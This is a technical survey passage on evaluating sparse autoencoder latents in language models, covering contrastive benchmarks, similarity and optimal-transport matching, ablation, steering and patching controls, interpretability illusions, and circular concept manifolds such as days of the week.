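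Researchers can also use contrasting texts to score a dictionary without labels. For *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. One story in each pair describes the subject in an extreme form, and the other describes its opposite. For "computer", the first story is about a machine that solves every problem it is given, and the second is about a device that cannot add two numbers.

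Let V₁ and V₂ be the lists of each latent's average value over the first and second story. The contrastive score is the largest entry of |V₁ − V₂|, which is how much the stories differ on the latent that separates them most. The independence score is the largest difference between an entry of V₁ + V₂ and that entry's average over all story pairs, so it is high if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject. The benchmark adds the two scores and subtracts a penalty for dictionaries with more active latents.

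This total ranked pairs of dictionaries in the same order as SAEBench, an established set of tests, 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is probably a little high, because Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to maximise this agreement. The SAEBench score they used measures how well labels predict activation, so agreement with it is not evidence that a dictionary's labels avoid collisions.

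A high score is also not enough to identify the latent behind it. The two computer stories also differ in mood, so a latent for gloomy writing could separate them as well as one for computing power. Because the benchmark takes the largest entry, that one latent could determine the contrastive score for the whole dictionary. Testing a particular latent would require stories that differ only in the property on its label.

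### Three ways to compare two latents

McCann's score chooses rivals by when they fire, but it could also choose them by their directions or by what they do to the output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a similarity for each of these. Let fⱼ be the value of latent j on an input and uⱼ its decoder direction. Let gⱼ be the change in the network's output scores when researchers subtract the latent's contribution, fⱼuⱼ, from the activation. With averages taken over many inputs, the three similarities between latents j and k are:

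| Similarity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Direction | uⱼ·uₖ |
| Activation | average of fⱼfₖ ÷ √(average of fⱼ² × average of fₖ²) |
| Effect | average of gⱼ·gₖ ÷ √(average of ‖gⱼ‖² × average of ‖gₖ‖²) |

All three similarity measures equal 1 for a perfect match. Activation similarity cannot fall below 0, because latents' values are never negative, but the other two can be as low as −1.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have a direction similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. In one construction, every activation has the same direction u and only its length z varies. One latent represents the activations with z up to 2 and the other represents the longer ones, so both have the direction u but they never fire together. In another construction, every activation is z(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular. One latent has the direction u₁ and the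 other has u₂, but both always have the value z. In both constructions, the two latents reconstruct every activation exactly.

These constructions are possible, but training is unlikely to produce either in such a pure form. The latent for short activations would have to switch off as z grows, but a standard encoder's reading changes steadily with z. In the other construction, an L1 penalty would favour a single latent halfway between u₁ and u₂, for the reason Section 5 gave for merged latents. Milder disagreements are more plausible. For example, after a split, two latents may have nearly the same direction but fire on different kinds of text.

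Latents with similar directions don't always have similar effects either. For example, two latents with the directions (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.98. If later layers ignore the first neuron, only the second entries affect the output, so the two latents push it in opposite ways. Conversely, latents with perpendicular directions can have identical effects if later layers respond only to the sum of their values.

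If the output changes at the same constant rate for every input, the effect similarity has a simple form:

effect similarity = activation similarity × cos(Juⱼ, Juₖ)

Here J is the matrix from Section 3 that turns a change in the activation into a change in the output scores. Under this formula, two latents that never fire together have an effect similarity of 0, even if both promote the word "Norway" when active. A researcher looking for all the latents that promote a word should therefore compare the vectors Juⱼ and Juₖ and leave out the activation similarity.

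### Matching whole dictionaries

Comparing latents in pairs works poorly when one dictionary splits a latent that another keeps whole. Suppose dictionary A has a latent for French, while dictionary B has one for French recipes and another for all other French text. If each latent can have only one match, "French" is matched with "other French" and "French recipes" is left unmatched, although the two dictionaries contain the same information.

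Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It is often explained as moving piles of sand into holes. Here each latent in A is a pile and each latent in B is a hole. The size of a pile or hole is the latent's share of its dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is the average of its squared value. The cost of moving one unit from latent j to latent k is

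cⱼₖ = 2 × (1 − similarity of j and k)

The experiments use activation similarity, so the cost cⱼₖ is 0 if the activations of latents j and k are always proportional and 2 if the two never fire together. A transport plan specifies the amount of sand Pⱼₖ that moves from each pile j to each hole k, and it must empty every pile and fill every hole exactly. The best plan minimises the sum of cⱼₖPⱼₖ plus a small term that spreads the sand more evenly and makes the solution unique. The sum of cⱼₖPⱼₖ under this plan measures how different the dictionaries are, and each latent's share of it shows where they differ.

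If recipes account for 20% of the French latent's energy, the plan sends 20% of it to "French recipes" and 80% to "other French". The activation similarities are √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and √0.8 ≈ 0.89, so the total cost is 0.2 × 1.11 + 0.8 × 0.21 ≈ 0.39. The plan matches all of the French latent, but the split still counts as a difference between the dictionaries.

It handles absorption in a similar way. Suppose the word "snake" accounts for a tenth of the energy of a "starts with S" latent in one dictionary, and the snake latent in the other dictionary has absorbed that tenth. The plan sends 90% of the S latent to its counterpart and the absorbed 10% to the snake latent. These simple readings hold only when no other latents are involved, and in a full dictionary many latents compete for the same mass.

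Suvorikova and colleagues tried the method on a tiny language model trained on children's stories. They trained five 64-latent dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. Two latents from different dictionaries both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 98.75% of one latent's mass to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's mass. Almost all of the smaller latent had a counterpart in the larger one, but nearly half of the larger latent corresponded to something else, which a yes-or-no match would have hidden. The researchers caution that such fractions do not establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

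The result also depends on the texts. With the same five dictionaries, the average cost was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, but this small difference did not appear consistently in three larger models. In those models, latents that together held only 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the cost, so much of the disagreement between dictionaries involved weak or rare latents.

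These dictionaries all describe the same place in the network. Directions are harder to compare between layers, because each layer may arrange its activations differently. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, note that matching features by their decoder vectors works between consecutive layers but becomes less accurate across many layers. They use optimal transport differently, to measure the distance between two latents from the activations on which each one fires.

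### Maps of neighbouring latents

Before these formal comparisons, Templeton and colleagues examined latents with similar decoder directions in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent included latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite had less similar directions, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were less similar still. Around a latent for immunology, they found clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, and a separate cluster for legal and social immunity. Latents with closer directions therefore tended to have more closely related meanings.

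Such a map can help researchers find rival descriptions to test. Using the immunology map, for example, a researcher might check whether a latent labelled "immunity" also fires on diplomatic immunity. But the map is based only on how similar the latents' directions are, so it cannot show whether two neighbours fire on the same texts or affect the output in the same way. The Alcatraz latent is close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, though many texts mention only one of them.

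In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether a latent's neighbourhood predicts its reappearance when the dictionary is retrained from different random starting values. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M with three sets of starting values. They defined a latent's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They counted a latent as stable if both other dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

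Lim and colleagues found that stable latents tended to be in more crowded regions than unstable ones. When they compared a random stable latent with a random unstable one, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. How often the latents fired predicted stability much less well, at 61%. They had expected isolated latents to be more stable, because every training run would have to find them, while a crowded region would leave more freedom.

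A crowded latent might have more chances of finding a match nearby. To test this, the researchers rotated the other dictionaries at random, which preserves crowding within them but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that the matches were real, although all the runs used the training data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

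Lim and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that crowded regions contain important concepts that every dictionary needs latents for, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting values. Latents that arise by chance can still be meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that latents without a close counterpart in another run were often quite interpretable.

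If crowded latents also have the most neighbours with similar meanings, the most reproducible latents may be the hardest to label distinctively. Neither Lim and colleagues nor McCann tested this.

### Whether the set of active latents means more

A concept can be present in an activation without having its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York State would together specify New York City. If dictionaries often work this way, researchers should compare whole sets of active latents.

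Some evidence supports this. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups latents that fire together and alters each group's activity to see how the output changes. It reports that altering some groups has predictable effects on answers about particular countries. But in the groups found from prompts about Spain, none of the latents' descriptions mentioned Spain. The groups may carry a meaning that their members lack, or the descriptions may just be poor.

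*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) finds stable groups of latents for nouns, adjectives and other word classes. Adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activated more latents from the adjective group. However, the groups are not exclusive. For example, latents associated with adjectives often fire on nouns too.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested sets of active latents more directly. They measured the similarity of two texts by the overlap between their sets, using the same Jaccard ratio as McCann. On 30,000 passages of ordinary text, this produced coherent groups, such as passages about political meetings in particular cities, which shows that the sets carry meaning.

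The sets of latents did not match human concepts better than the original activations, however. Bolik and colleagues used words from psychology experiments in which people had sorted things into categories and rated how typical each was of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Clustering words by their sets of latents recovered the human categories slightly less well than clustering them by the cosine similarity of their activations. Neither the sets nor the activations reproduced the typicality ratings well, and the correlations for the sets were mostly close to zero.

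When the researchers then added adjectives to a noun, typically 20–60% of the latents that had been active on the noun stopped firing. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". The share that stopped firing grew as the researchers added more adjectives, up to five. They found similar trends in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

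This is compatible with the result for "loyal dog". The "loyal dog" study looked at the latents that a new word adds to the sentence, while Bolik and colleagues looked at the noun's tokens, where attention has already mixed in information from the adjective.

Absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" might take over from one for "shovel", does not seem to explain the lost latents, because Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption but lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues judged interference between overlapping directions too weak to account for the losses. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used some of them. On the noun itself, about 80% of these previously active latents had readings close to zero, and few had strongly negative ones.

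The measure may exaggerate the change, because it counts a latent that goes from barely active to inactive the same as one that goes from strongly active to inactive. Weighting latents by their activation values would show how much of the noun's representation changes. Until someone does that, the experiment is better evidence that active latents shouldn't be treated as a fixed list of properties than that the information is missing.

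### Why the dictionary matters

Every comparison in this section depends on which latents the dictionary contains. In the neighbourhood that Templeton and colleagues mapped, their smallest dictionary had one "San Francisco" latent, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven. The label "San Francisco" might therefore identify a single latent in the smallest dictionary but fit eleven in the largest, although the network is the same.

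A dictionary can also lack a latent for a neighbouring concept that the network represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. A latent for one borough might look distinctive only because the dictionary has no latent for the borough next to it. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the latent with latents from dictionaries of other sizes, and by testing it on texts about neighbouring concepts, including those without latents.

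Comparison can show that a latent responds to French recipes but not to French news or Italian recipes, which is a stronger claim than that it responds to French recipes. But it rules out only the alternatives that researchers included, on the texts and by the similarity measure they chose. The claim also describes one latent relative to the others in its dictionary, and the network itself may separate concepts differently.

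## Testing an identification by changing activations

A network may not use a latent even if the latent's label is accurate and fits no other latent, because activations can contain information that no later layer uses. Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation along it while the network runs and measuring the effect on the output. This gives stronger evidence than observing when a latent fires, but a change can have the expected effect for the wrong reason, or have no effect even though the network uses the feature.

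### Ablation, steering and patching

In the small example from Section 1, French sentence A had a projection of 5 on the French direction and the English sentence had a projection of 1.6. Let v be that direction, x the French activation and y the English one. Researchers commonly make one of these changes to x:

| Change | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − (x·v)v | 0 |
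| Steering with α = −2 | x − 2v | 3 |
| Patching from the English sentence | x + (y·v − x·v)v | 1.6 |

Ablation tests whether the network needs the component along v. Steering tests whether increasing or decreasing that component changes the output. Patching tests whether the network then behaves, with respect to the concept, as if it had been given the other sentence. Patching uses a value that the network produced, whereas the 0 left by ablation may lie outside the range of values the component takes in either language.

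Researchers can also patch a whole activation, or the output of one component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activation from this run, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are. Marks and Tegmark used this kind of patching on their Toronto and Chicago statements (Section 2). Patching along a single direction is more ambitious because it is meant to find the exact part of the activation that carries the concept.

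### Editing one latent

The obvious way to edit a latent is to run the autoencoder, change the latent's value from fⱼ to f′ⱼ, and pass the new reconstruction to the next layer. But the reconstruction x̂ differs from the activation by an error, e = x − x̂, and this method discards the error along with making the edit. That alone can do a lot of damage, as it did when Gao and colleagues passed reconstructions to GPT-4 without editing anything (Section 4). Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding the error back, which simplifies to

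x′ = x + (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)uⱼ

where uⱼ is the latent's decoder direction. If the value stays the same, so does the activation.

The three directions at 120° from Section 4 show the difference. On the activation u₁ + u₂ = (0.5, 0.87), the first two latents each had a value of 0.5. Suppose a researcher wants to switch off the first:

| Procedure | Activation passed on |
|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Reconstruction without any edit | (0.25, 0.43) |
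| Reconstruction with latent 1 set to 0 | (−0.25, 0.43) |
| Error-preserving edit with latent 1 set to 0 | (0, 0.87) |
| For comparison, the second feature alone | (−0.5, 0.87) |

Here the reconstruction moves the activation by 0.5, as far as the intended edit does. The error-preserving edit avoids this extra change but removes only half of the first feature, because the latent's value was 0.5 and the feature's strength was 1. If removing a latent has little effect, the latent's value may be lower than the strength of a feature that the network depends on.

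### Controls

An effect means little until researchers know what other changes would have done. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest choosing controls to suit the claim, and their suggestions include:

- an edit that leaves the latent's value unchanged, to measure any damage done by the procedure itself
- a change of the same size in a random direction
- replacement values that occur on real inputs
- measurements of outputs that should stay the same

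Comparing against a random direction matters most when the change is large. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied AION-1, a transformer trained on data from sky surveys. One of its inputs is a map that marks where a survey's software detected objects. Moving the marks by 25 pixels lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%, although the image was unchanged. Kendiukhov then tried to undo this by steering with the difference between the average activations for correct and displaced maps. At strength 4, this vector recovered 46% of the lost brightness, and a random vector of the same length recovered 5%. At strength 8, the figures were 89% and 66%, so the stronger intervention recovered more brightness, but most of its effect did not depend on the direction.

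A uniformly random direction can be too weak a control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. The difference between the activations of two unrelated texts is a stricter control, since it tends to lie along directions in which activations vary more.

Natural replacement values help keep the activation in a region that occurred in training. A latent set to ten times its usual maximum may push the activation outside that region, where the network's behaviour reveals little about how it processes ordinary text. Even values that are ordinary individually can form an unnatural combination, as with the vector in Section 3 that produced a feline that was not an animal.

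Off-target measurements test how specific the effect is. Deng and colleagues' language latents did well on such a test (Section 1), but steering towards refusal can impair abilities unrelated to harmful requests. This side effect suggests that "refusal" is an incomplete description of what the direction does, though it doesn't cancel the main effect.

### A patch that works by another route

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can pass an output test without finding the direction that the network uses. Their example is a network with three neurons. Suppose that its activation is (1, 0, 1) for French and (−1, 0, −1) for English, and that its output is

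2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

The output is therefore 1 for French and −1 for English. Only neuron 3 produces this difference. Neuron 1 encodes the language, but the output doesn't depend on it, and neuron 2 is always 0, although changing it could change the output.

Now patch the French activation from the English one along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines the first two neurons. The projections are 0.71 for French and −0.71 for English, so the patch subtracts 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (1, 1, 0). This takes the first two neurons from (1, 0) to (0, −1):

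| What is patched | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 completely | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The last two patches both give exactly the English output, but the one along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves neuron 3 at its French value. It uses the language information in neuron 1, which has no effect on the output, to change neuron 2, which the network was not using. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Steering can mislead even more easily, since adding −1 to neuron 2 alone also changes the output to −1, although that neuron carries no information about language.

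They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model finds the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal. The multilayer perceptron in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

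Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They patched between sentences in which the names had swapped places and measured the percentage by which this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference switched to the wrong name on average.

| What is patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
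|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer 8 perceptron | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part that the perceptron's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

As in the small network, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole component had none of the intended effect. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the perceptron's output also eliminated most of the direction's effect, but a similar removal from the residual-stream direction still left an effect of 127.5%. The perceptron has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output.

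In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the evidence for an "interpretability illusion" and the name. They regard the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything, because their own experiments with the same method often change far more answers as predicted. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components can contribute to one signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

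The reply's other objection is that the trimming test also rejects the correct direction in the three-neuron network. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of neuron 3's direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector produces only 20% of the original effect. But if researchers rescale it to length 1, it becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives the full effect. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leads to the same rescaled vector, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network with either scaling. The test is more informative for GPT-2, where the perceptron has 768 outputs instead of one.

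Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that "illusion" is the wrong word for a fact about how a network distributes information. The small network computes x, which can equally be described as x − x + x, with two copies that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in their small network, because rotating its neurons would exchange the roles of the directions, but they find this explanation implausible for language models, where it would require cancelling copies in many perceptrons. The earlier tracing of GPT-2's attention heads supports Makelov and colleagues' view for the names, but the patch alone could not have settled the question.

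The difference in means is less prone to this problem. In the three-neuron network it is (2, 0, 2), where the second entry is 0 because neuron 2 has the same average in both languages. Patching along it gives (−1, 0, −1), the natural English activation. The main risk is with directions trained to change the output, since training can use any pathway that changes it. A latent could in principle read neuron 1 and write to neuron 2, but training the dictionary would discourage this, because writing to a neuron that is always 0 makes the reconstruction worse.

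### Why a feature can look dispensable

Ablation can fail in the other direction, by having no effect on a task for which the network uses the feature. Suppose two neurons both carry the strength of "French", and a later layer uses whichever value is larger:

output = max(neuron 1, neuron 2)

On a French text, both neurons and the output are 1. Setting either neuron to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Something similar may explain why removing two French latents together did more damage in some layers than the separate removals combined (Section 1).

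The second copy need not be active beforehand. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others, who found components in language models that become active only after an earlier component is removed. These backup components hide the effect of the removal, even though the network normally relies on the earlier component.

Steering and patching can likewise miss a neuron's role. If the output were the smaller of the two values, raising only neuron 1 on an English text would have no effect, because neuron 2 would still be 0. Researchers can look for such cases by changing groups of latents together, and by testing both removal from French texts and insertion into English ones. These checks are more important for dictionaries because of splitting and absorption. Removing one of several latents for a concept underestimates the concept's role, and removing a latent that has absorbed a second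 concept affects both concepts.

### Detection and steering with known concepts

In 2025, two large evaluations compared dictionaries with simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, for two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the positive set was texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to express it, and the negative set was ordinary answers from the model under study. The difference in means and the probes used 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included near misses, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

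For detection, the table gives the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For steering, a judge model rated how well each answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering scores combine these ratings on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
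| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |

The concepts came from the latents' own labels, which should have helped the dictionaries because every concept had a latent to match. But if a label was wrong, its latent scored badly for not matching a concept it never represented. The difference in means was computed from texts written to fit the label, so a wrong label could not lower its score in this way. Choosing the latent from labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection, which suggests that bad labels or poor matches caused much of it. Word counts also did well, which suggests that the synthetic texts were fairly easy to recognise from their vocabulary.

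Selecting latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. The latent that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it (Section 6), so this result does not show how well the best available latent would steer. The difference in means also beat the labelled latent on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. The dictionaries for the 2B model were a poor fit because they came from its base version, before it was trained to follow instructions.

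In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and reached steering scores close to those of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. LoRA had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. Much of the reason for the dictionaries' poor steering scores may therefore be how researchers chose and labelled latents. But a supervised procedure loses one advantage of dictionaries, which is that they don't require labelled examples of the concept.

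The other evaluation was a sparse probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, it covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the latents of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one class was much rarer than the other. The latents are calculated from the activations, so they cannot add information. They could still have made a concept easier to learn from a few examples, but they did not in these tests.

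Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this study compared latents with a classifier that received only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling latents over many tokens looked less impressive when the competing classifier could also use many tokens. The models, data and selection of latents also differed, so the choice of competing classifier may not fully explain the disagreement. Neither result shows which method finds the network's own features.

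### Choosing the output language

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. They asked the model 70 questions in each of 32 languages and steered it towards each language in turn. The score combines the share of answers in the right language with a judge model's rating of their relevance. Steering with the difference in means averaged 84.5 at layer 20, while the same subtraction on a dictionary's latents (Section 1) averaged 42.3 at layer 25. Telling the model in English which language to use scored 67.7.

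Dictionaries were available for only five layers, including layer 20. The dictionary did best at layer 25, so its average at layer 20 cannot have been higher, and the choice of layer alone does not explain the gap. The strengths are a more serious confound. The dictionary was tried at strengths of 5, 10 and 15, and 15 worked best, so a higher strength might have worked better. Strengths are also not comparable between the methods, because the dictionary's strength applies to the list of latent values, and the length of the resulting change in the activation depends on how the latents' directions overlap.

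Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error may have caused the lower score. Their edit kept the error, so it did not damage the activation directly. But reconstruction error could still have changed the steering vector. Let d be the ordinary difference in means between the target and source languages. Because the decoder only adds up directions, subtracting the average latent values and decoding the result gives

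d − (average error in the target language − average error in the source language)

At the same layer, the two methods can steer in different directions only if the dictionary's average error differs between the two languages, meaning that it systematically misses something that distinguishes them. This could happen if its training data contained little text in some languages, as Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest. Consistent with this, the dictionary scored 85.4 for Chinese and 64.6 for French but only 10.0 for Japanese, while the difference in means scored at least 84.6 for all three.

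This comparison provides little evidence about individual latents, because the dictionary's vector combined all of them. Gurgurov and colleagues cite other work in which changing a single latent produced the intended language up to 90% of the time.

### How far an activation has to turn

Another kind of test doesn't require researchers to specify the right output. If a network represents features in superposition, it has to tolerate some interference between them, so it might suppress small changes in most directions but respond to small changes along its own features. In a preliminary experiment, researchers tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B by rotating activations without changing their length:

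x(θ) = ‖x‖(cos θ · x̂ + sin θ · w)

Here x̂ is the activation's direction, and w is a perpendicular direction chosen to turn the activation towards the candidate. The researchers increased the angle θ at an early layer and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

The researchers used contrast directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, each computed from 30 matched prompts per class. On new prompts, rotating activations towards these directions produced a response at much smaller angles than rotating them towards dictionary directions, which mostly behaved like random ones. The pattern held when the researchers added vectors instead of rotating, measured changes in the model's predictions, or intervened at a later layer. In Qwen, the effect on the text was strongest at a rotation of about 20° towards Mandarin, where about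 80% of output tokens were in Mandarin.

This is some evidence that the contrast directions matter to the network, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison with latents. English and Mandarin differ in script, vocabulary and grammar, so the contrast direction probably combines many features, while a latent is meant to capture only one. An extreme value of one feature might have little effect on a network that still responds to small, coordinated changes in many. The main test also used latents already active on the prompt, so it strengthened something already present instead of changing one concept into another. Latents active on the opposite class gave similar results, so this is less likely to explain the difference. To test whether the number of features explains it, researchers could turn the activation towards a combination of latents that together distinguish the two languages.

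The test also counts any large downstream change as a response, regardless of how that change affects the meaning of the text. It can therefore suggest that a direction is important to the network's computation without showing which concept the direction represents.

### A pre-registered comparison in astronomy

Kendiukhov also tested whether dictionaries could undo the effect of a displaced detection map in AION-1, having fixed the question and the steering strength in advance. He trained 15 dictionaries with different sizes, numbers of active latents and random starting values. From each, he built a steering vector from the latents whose activity differed most between correct and displaced maps. He then scaled all the vectors to the same length and tested them on 192 new objects:

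| Source of the vector | Lost brightness recovered |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| Dictionaries | 26.0–74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4% |

All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, but only two beat the difference in means. Changing only the random starting values moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than the gap between the median dictionary and the difference in means. Reconstruction error did not help in choosing a good dictionary. The dictionary with the lowest error recovered 53.5%, and the one that steered best had the highest error.

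The task suited the difference in means unusually well, because the aim was to undo the same change Kendiukhov had computed it from. He also chose latents by how their activity differed, not by their effect on the output, which may have put the dictionaries at a disadvantage, as it may have in AxBench. The test covered one concept at one layer of one model. Its most general lesson is that a comparison using a single dictionary can favor either method by chance. This matters most for studies of one concept. AxBench used 500 concepts, so much of the luck in how well a dictionary captured any one of them should have averaged out.

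### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that dictionaries often do worse in such comparisons, but argue that the comparisons test the wrong use. In detection and steering, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, which is all a probe or a difference in means requires. A dictionary is most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because it provides a long list of candidates to search.

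Their first example is work led by Movva on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a dictionary on vectors that represent whole headlines, picked the latents that best predicted the number of clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than searching the original vectors, prompting a language model, or using topic models or common phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

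In the second example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active right after the first line, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before writing the second. The researchers then intervened on the model, and the results supported this. To find the same thing with a contrast direction, someone would have had to suspect "rabbit" in advance.

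Errors in a dictionary also do less harm when researchers use it only to suggest hypotheses. A latent that misses a third of the relevant headlines is a poor detector, but it may still suggest a good hypothesis. Researchers can then test that hypothesis without the latent, by labeling the headlines directly and checking whether the concept predicts clicks.

However, the two examples support different claims. The headline study shows that a dictionary can find useful patterns in text, which it could do even if the network that produced the vectors did not use those directions. Only the rhyming study concerns a network's own computation, and its conclusion relied on interventions. That study also did not test whether another list of candidates, such as the network's neurons, would have led to the same discovery. Neurons are an obvious alternative to test if they are as readable as the studies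 in Section 5 suggest.

Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important, and that dictionaries are improving at those tasks too. Researchers can also use a dictionary to find a candidate concept, then write positive and negative examples of it, compute a contrast direction, and test by intervention whether the network uses the concept.

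## Concepts that vary continuously

A contrast direction suits a concept that is either present or absent in a text, such as being in French. But the day of the week, the year, a temperature or a colour can take many values, and a researcher may want to know which value the network represents. The activations for these values often lie along a curve or surface, called a concept manifold. Locating a point on a curve can require more than one direction, and a sparse autoencoder may split the curve across many latents.

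### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the results. In both models, the days of the week appeared in calendar order around a circle in one group, and the months did so in another. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

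Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The step from Monday to Tuesday is a vector of length 0.87, and each later step has the same length but points 51° further round than the one before. The seventh step returns to Monday, so the steps add up to zero. A researcher who pairs each day with the next and averages the differences therefore gets no direction for "later". Leaving out the pair from Sunday to Monday doesn't help, because the other six steps add up to the vector from Monday to Sunday, which moves Monday one day back.

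Individual days do have contrast directions. Monday minus the average of the other six days points straight at Monday, and the projections on it are:

| Day | Projection |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

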